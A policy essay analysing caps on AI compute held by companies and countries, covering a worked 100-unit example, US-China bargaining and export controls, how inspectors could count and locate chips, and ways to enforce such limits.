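Regulators have more power when a foreign state-owned company needs their permission. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked the authorisation that let China Telecom's American subsidiary provide telephone services in the United States. A US licence for large data centres could work similarly, but it would cover only those in the United States.

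### An example with 100 units

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Country A has 75, a share close to that of the United States. Four private firms there hold 28, 20, 14 and 8 units, and the government holds 5. Country B has 10. Its government runs 6 and private firms hold 4. Several other countries hold the remaining 15.

The table shows how six rules would change these holdings if nobody added new chips and if, under the country cap, A sold its excess to countries other than B.

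| Rule | A's largest firm | A's government | A's total | B's government | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 5 | 75 | 6 | 10 |
| Vertical separation in A | 28 | 5 | 75 | 6 | 10 |
| 15% company cap in A; A's government buys the excess | 15 | 23 | 75 | 6 | 10 |
| Exports stop below a ratio of 10 to 1 | 28 | 5 | 75 | 6 | 10 |
| 40% country cap | A decides | A decides | 40 | 6 | 10 |
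| 15% of the world for every holder | 15 | Up to 15 | Up to 75 | 6 | 10 |
| 15% of its country for every holder | 11.25 | Up to 11.25 | Up to 75 | 1.5 | 10 |

Vertical separation has no effect on any number in the table, because the largest firm's cloud business could keep all 28 units.

The company cap, measured against the world total, would make A's two largest firms give up chips:

(28 − 15) + (20 − 15) = 18 units

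The other two firms could take only 8 of these before reaching the cap, so at least 10 would have to go to new firms, foreign buyers or the government. If A's government bought all 18, it would hold 23 units and become the largest holder in the world, so a law meant to stop any firm from dominating would have helped the state to dominate. This is plausible because governments can borrow more than most start-ups, and Ramzanali has already proposed a public cloud built from data centres left stranded by a crash.

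The export rule also leaves every holding unchanged at first. A has 7.5 times as much compute as B, which is below the required ratio, so A stops selling chips to B. B keeps its 10 units and can still make more. Sales could resume if A reached 100 units while B stayed at 10. B's government could raise its own holding to 10 by taking over the 4 private units, and the ratio would not change.

Only the country cap reduces A's total. To get down to 40%, A could transfer 35 units to other countries. If it retired chips instead, the world total would shrink too, and A would have to scrap about 58. It could also stop growing and wait for everyone else:

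75 ÷ 0.40 = 187.5 units

The rest of the world's stock would have to grow from 25 units to 112.5, which would take a little over two years if it doubled every year. Throughout that time, A's government could take chips from its own firms without breaking the cap.

### One cap for governments and companies

A cap on every holder, including governments, would prevent A's government from buying all 18 surplus units. If the cap were 15% of the world total, the government could buy only 10. The two smaller firms could buy the other 8, and each of the five holders in A would then have 15 units.

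B's government would be unaffected, because its 6 units are only 6% of the world total. But it has 60% of the compute within B, far more than any private firm there, so a limit measured against each country's own total would apply to it. At a limit of 15%, it would have to transfer 4.5 of its 6 units to others. Such a low limit would be awkward, since every country would need at least seven separate holders. At 50%, B's government would be the only holder in either country above the limit.

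B could try to avoid the national limit by dividing its 6 units equally among three state-owned carriers. Each would have 20% of the country's compute, under the 50% limit. Under the Commission's approach in the EDF case, they would count as one holder again, with 60%.

A limit on the share of world compute restrains a holder that could dominate other countries, while a limit on the share of national compute restrains one that could dominate its own. B's government might pose little threat to A but a serious one to B's citizens, who have few other sources of compute. In a country with very little AI compute, the government would exceed a strict national limit as soon as it opened the first data centre, so the rule would need an exemption for small totals.

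The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a national total with limits on individual sites. Each country may have no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, counting government and private stocks together. It may have one small-scale production facility, and another for protective purposes that can make up to 10 kilograms a year. Governments must also pass laws that bind people and companies on their territory. A compute treaty could similarly limit each country's total compute and the share of it that any ministry or company holds. Governments would find this much harder to accept for AI chips because, unlike nerve agents, they have many peaceful uses.

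A combined cap also needs a rule for compute that a government could commandeer. If those chips counted as the government's, A's government would hold 75 units and B's would hold 10. A limit on each holder's share of world compute would then become a cap on each country's share. A limit on each holder's share of its own country's compute would be impossible to meet, because every government with broad emergency powers would hold 100%. It makes more sense to count only the chips that a government owns or controls and to restrict its power to take the rest.

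Some American legislators want to narrow that power for reasons unrelated to compute. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the Defense Production Act's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president would still decide when to declare a national emergency. The bill would also stop the government from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible 180-day extension. Even if that limit applied to compute, a government could finish several large training runs within that period, because each takes only months.

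The act is temporary, and most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill was to extend them to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The powers had already lapsed briefly in late 2025. But Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times since 1950, so a cap that relied on the act expiring would be unreliable.

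Pooling would put some chips beyond the ordinary reach of any one government, as long as no member had voting control of the pool and the technical safeguards worked.

For everything else, a country cap limits how much compute a state can use in total and lets domestic law decide how that compute is divided. With 40 units, A could leave 35 with its firms and 5 with its government, or nationalise all 40. Other countries would face the same total either way, but the division would matter a great deal to A's own citizens, especially if their leaders wanted to use AI to seize power.

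## Would governments accept a limit, and could they be held to it?

A cap on a country's total compute includes its government's compute, but only if that government agrees to the cap. A government can cap a company's compute without the company's consent. Congress, for example, could cap Google's compute, demand its records and ask a court to punish it for exceeding the limit. No outside authority can impose a law on China or the United States, and neither has to admit inspectors or obey a foreign court.

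### Why China might refuse a limit

A government will accept a limit only if it expects to do better with one than without. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Their subject is "pacing", an agreement to develop AI more slowly, but a limit on compute shares raises the same problem. A treaty that froze each country's current share of compute would keep China far behind the United States, even if it learned to make many more chips.

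Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten China's AI industry with "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious way to do this is to restrict trade in chips and rented computing power. The threat would make refusal less attractive, because China would expect to fall further behind without a treaty.

How much further depends on China's own factories. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It projects the American lead under two policies:

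| American policy | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly enforce controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

A US treaty offer that fixed the ratio at 8 to 1 would leave China better off only if China otherwise expected 17 to 1. In the other three cases, China would have relatively more compute without a treaty. On these figures, the threat works only if Chinese leaders believe that the United States would carry it out and doubt that their own factories could make up the difference. They might still sign for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of AI, or if the treaty let China's share rise over time.

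### Whether restrictions should end with a deal

Many American supporters of export controls want the United States to extend its compute lead over China before making any deal, or instead of making one. Rhodium Group describes this as the view of Anthropic and many technology hawks. They think the United States has a limited time to use its lead, and can safely slow its own companies only if China slows down too. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, concedes that a verifiable limit with China may not be achievable. If he is right, a larger lead would still be useful, because American companies could spend more time on safety without being overtaken.

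Both camps would begin by restricting China's supply of chips. But Goldstein and Salib's threat also needs a believable promise to relax the restrictions, since China gains little by signing if they stay in place. Chinese commentators already doubt American motives. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes experts who say that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who oppose slowing it both aim to contain China.

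The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that governments should keep trade out of AI safety talks. She cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that such talks could become another attempt to hold the country back. She wants the talks to do no more than help each government learn what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it. Leaving trade out would make such talks easier to start, but it would be harder to do in talks about compute shares, because chips are the two countries' main trade dispute.

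### How much pressure the United States can apply

A threat to withhold chips is weak if China doesn't want them. In December 2025, Semafor reported that the White House planned to let approved Chinese customers buy chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, to keep them dependent on American technology. The Chinese government had its own reasons to refuse. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy from Nvidia. In May 2026, a column in The Washington Times said restrictions on both sides were blocking the trade.

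Chinese companies are keener on American chips than their government is. They have ordered H200s in large numbers and already rent many American chips abroad. Losing the rented capacity would hurt them immediately, while losing future deliveries would hurt them gradually. Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that China promised "necessary measures" when the United States moved against rented compute in November.

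China can apply pressure too. Stan notes that a deadline on a minerals deal was approaching at the time. Chinese companies refine most of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and motors, and the Chinese government restricted exports of them during the 2025 trade dispute. American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales to China while trade talks stalled that autumn, according to a Reuters report that ChinaFile quotes. In October 2026 China proposed restricting its technology exports, including AI, on national security grounds, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

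Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to either policy. That makes the threat of strict enforcement less believable, and a partly enforced threat would give China a reason to build its own chips and time to do it.

The United States could test Goldstein and Salib's argument by offering to lift its controls in stages while the permitted ratio narrowed on a fixed schedule. If China bargained over the numbers, permanent second place was probably the main obstacle. If it refused even a path to parity, it must object to something else, perhaps foreign inspectors in its data centres. An American president would have to be willing to make such an offer, and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

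### What governments agreed to in autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments moved closer to talking about AI in the autumn of 2026, but not to limiting compute. In September, when American AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao reports that President Xi Jinping spent the same weekend at a summit in New Delhi, promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI in developing countries. Chinese political leaders also criticised the executives' proposal, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026).

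Xi visited the White House later that month. In its account of the meeting, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its own account, China said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than arms control.

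In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in the written statements issued after the talks.

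On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover subjects including human oversight, the reporting of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Countries could follow such a compact without giving up any chips. By early December 2026, none of these initiatives had set a limit on compute for countries or companies.

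Talks of this kind can still help governments prepare to negotiate a limit. In the first American-Soviet talks on strategic arms, which began in 1969, the Soviet delegates relied on American figures for Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union did not formally supply its own figures until the second treaty, signed in 1979. If the new dialogue led China and the United States to exchange figures for their stocks of AI chips, they would have a starting point for negotiating shares.

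### How inspectors would count a country's chips

A regulator checking a company can start with its business records. To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses and for how long. Ansari rates these records, and customer accounts that a provider can suspend, as usable now for domestic regulation. The records do not cover chips that a company runs for itself, so a company cap would also need declarations and site visits.

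Inspectors checking a country would have to build up the total from several sources:

chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired = chips in the country

If the records showed 2 million H100-equivalents and the government declared 1.8 million, it would have to explain the missing 200,000. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

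It also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the start, whereas a hidden data centre could be almost anywhere. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, which makes any single site less important. Export controls make tracking easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

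Sales records already show who owns most of the world's AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. It is much harder to establish where the chips are, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres had located only about 15% of the total.

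### Finding chips that nobody declared

Whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre depends mainly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it.

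Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to investigate individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

These results assume that nobody is hiding a data centre. A government could put one underground, or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that on the order of a million chips have no known owner, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster.

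Hidden chips would undermine a share cap less than a ban on training. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add about 6% to China's estimated stock and 0.5% to the world's, so it would rarely put a country over its limit. Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, the same site could complete a prohibited run in a few hours. A million hidden chips would be a serious breach of either agreement, but if the world's stock doubled every year and inspectors tracked all new chips, their share of it would shrink from 5% to about 1% in two years.

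### Which methods are ready

The most detailed study of how to check AI agreements describes six separate layers of verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Three of the layers are technical:

- **Security features inside chips** would record what each chip did.
- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work.
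- **Sensors**, such as power meters, would show whether the declared work accounted for all the activity in a data centre.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone. The technical layers still need substantial research, and until that is done a determined government could probably get around them. Governments could use the human layers with little preparation, but whistleblowers and interviews work less well if only a few loyal people know about a violation.

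| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production, sales and trade records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now where companies or governments cooperate |
| Declarations and site visits | How many chips are at known sites | Usable now with access |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Usable now without permission |
| Electricity records | Sites that may need a visit | Usable now if power companies cooperate |
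| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Nearly ready, but results are uncertain |
| Timing a chip's replies to nearby servers | Whether the chip is where its owner says | Likely within a few years |
| Features inside chips, network taps and sensors | What the chips are doing | Needs years of research |

Verifying a limit on each country's total compute mostly requires the methods at the top of the table. The least developed methods show how chips are used, which matters much less for counting them than for enforcing a training ban. A country limit is therefore one of the easier AI agreements to verify. It would be harder to verify if it also counted chips that a country's companies rented abroad, because inspectors would then need customer records from cloud companies in Malaysia or Singapore.

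Governments would also have to trust the inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China each verify compliance independently, so that neither has to accept findings from the other or from an international agency. Baker and colleagues warn that checks could expose commercial and military secrets, and propose limiting checks to sites that use thousands of AI chips. In return for accepting inspections, a country might be able to buy chips it cannot buy now because of export controls.

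Trials would show whether these methods work. A government could hide a cluster of known size on its own territory and ask a team of foreign inspectors to find it, then repeat the exercise with smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may already be able to find much smaller clusters.

### How many chips Huawei makes

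China's own chip production is the hardest number in the count to establish from outside. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the gap may come from what each counted. Huawei had stockpiled processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and finished chips containing them may or may not count as Huawei's own production. Huawei's 910C chip also contains two processors, so counting processors gives a higher figure than counting finished chips.

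The difference is large enough to decide whether a country has broken a treaty. An H100, like an H200, has about 32% more processing power than a 910C. If all the disputed chips were 910Cs, they would amount to about 450,000 H100-equivalents:

600,000 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 450,000

If China's true stock were 450,000 above the estimate of 1.8 million, a difference of 25%, the American lead would be 6.7 to 1. If it were 450,000 below, the lead would be about 11 to 1. Under a limit of 10 to 1, China would be in breach in the first case and have room to grow in the second.

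Inspectors inside the factories could resolve most of this uncertainty. They could compare Huawei's production records with its purchases of high-bandwidth memory, since each chip model needs a known number of memory units. A one-off disclosure covering 2025 would show how accurate the outside estimates were and how much an agreement would have to rely on inspectors.

### Why counting chips might not be enough

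The R Street Institute objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. It also warns that countries could cheat in secret, because a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The countries that complied did not anticipate it.

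The warning is a strong objection to a treaty that limits research or capability, because inspectors can't reliably tell from a laboratory's algorithms how powerful its next model will be. But they can count chips without knowing what any model can do. Chips are also harder to hide than germs, because a biological weapons programme can grow its own material from a small sample, while a large AI cluster needs thousands of chips from a few factories. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also did not provide for routine inspections, so its failure mainly shows what can happen without them.

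R Street's point still applies to counting chips, because two countries could both comply fully while one found a much better training method and moved far ahead. A government that had accepted a cap on chips to get equal capability would then feel cheated, even though nobody had broken the treaty.

### Making a company comply

Courts can enforce a cap on a company in steps. They can subpoena records and witnesses, then impose fines, and, if the company still refuses to comply, force it to sell its excess data centres. The company is unlikely to be able to ignore the order, because the same legal system can reach its buildings, bank accounts and managers.

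Enforcement through the courts can be slow. The US Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. The department sued Google over its search business in 2020. A judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both cases were about whether the company's conduct was unlawful. A numerical cap would leave less to argue about, although a company could still dispute the count and keep buying chips during the case. A law could prevent that by blocking new deliveries to any company over the limit until the case ended.

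A company could not escape a limit by making its own chips. Google designs its own, but an American court could still order it to stop installing them or to sell them.

### Making a state comply

Governments can punish other governments only by their own actions, and each option has costs for the country that uses it.

Sanctions work slowly and often fail against a government that is determined to have a weapon. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested its first bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. China's economy is hundreds of times larger, and sanctions on it would also hurt the countries that imposed them.

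**Supply cut-offs** match the offence more closely. If China exceeded its limit, the United States and its allies could stop selling it chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. That would slow the growth of China's compute but leave it with every chip it already had, so a country could buy heavily within the rules before breaking them and lose only future deliveries.

Remote licensing could restrict chips that a country already owned. Ansari describes a design in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance if it does not receive a renewed licence. The technology is not ready, and Ansari cites estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Many governments would also refuse to build their economies on chips that a foreign power could switch off.

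**Sabotage** is faster but riskier. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, computer code that destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and is usually attributed to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. Escalation would be far more dangerous with China than with Iran. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, argues that a preventive war against a competitor of similar strength would probably do the United States extreme harm.

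**Withdrawal** is the simplest response. If one country breaks the treaty, the others stop obeying it too. This deters cheating only if the others would start building again soon enough to matter. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019, a delay that would be very long in AI.

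The United States would be the hardest country to punish for a violation, because it has the most compute and its own companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could interrupt its chip supply, but both depend on American military protection. China could withhold rare earths or leave the treaty, though it would leave with far fewer chips than the United States has.

### How long other countries would have to respond

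An agreement can fail if inspectors catch a violation too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips.

If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, 81% of its progress at first comes from copying what the leader already knows. It has less left to copy as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months, and the leader has up to 12 months to notice and respond. But compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. After two years the follower has 16 times as many chips and, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, can do research about four times as fast. It could then close the same gap in 5.7 months.

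When countries have less time to respond, they need more monitoring, which eventually costs a country more than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause of five years.

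These dates depend on assumed values, and Gan presents them as an illustration, but the reasoning has two consequences for compute shares. First, a cap that fixed each country's share but let the total grow would not stop the response time from shrinking, because both countries would keep adding chips. A limit on the total stock would stop it, at least in the model. Second, equal shares are the split China is most likely to accept, but they are harder to police and would make cheating most dangerous. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

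Governments often react more slowly than this. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of giving Chinese customers access to American chips, and delayed trade restrictions against it for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its restricted list on 23 November 2026, after the case became a public scandal. Enforcing a treaty against China would be a much bigger decision, and American officials would probably take longer to make it unless they had agreed on a response in advance.

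### If China makes its own chips

Chinese chip production affects every stage of an agreement. It weakens the threat to cut off supply, and it means that some of the chips to be counted are made in factories that foreign inspectors cannot visit without permission. It also weakens each form of punishment. A supply cut-off would do little harm to a country that could make enough chips and memory at home, and wider sanctions would lose their most damaging part. That country could also replace damaged chips sooner after sabotage, and it would lose less by leaving a treaty.

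Export controls may speed up a rival's efforts to develop its own technology. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict controls can backfire by encouraging such efforts, while overly loose ones are easy to evade. Supporters of strict controls answer that the Chinese government is pursuing self-reliance anyway, so selling it chips would only add to its stock in the meantime.

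Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking, on which most enforcement depends, to end between 2032 and 2036. The more advanced verification tools could take six to eight years to develop and spread, so they might arrive just as governments lose the power to insist on them. China's output of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory over the next few years will show whether 2032 or 2036 is the closer estimate. If Huawei remains limited by memory, a supply cut-off will stay a serious threat into the 2030s. If its production grows as fast as Rhodium Group's optimistic case assumes, the American lead would be only about 5 to 1 by 2030 even under strict controls, and a treaty would depend much more on China's own reasons for keeping it.
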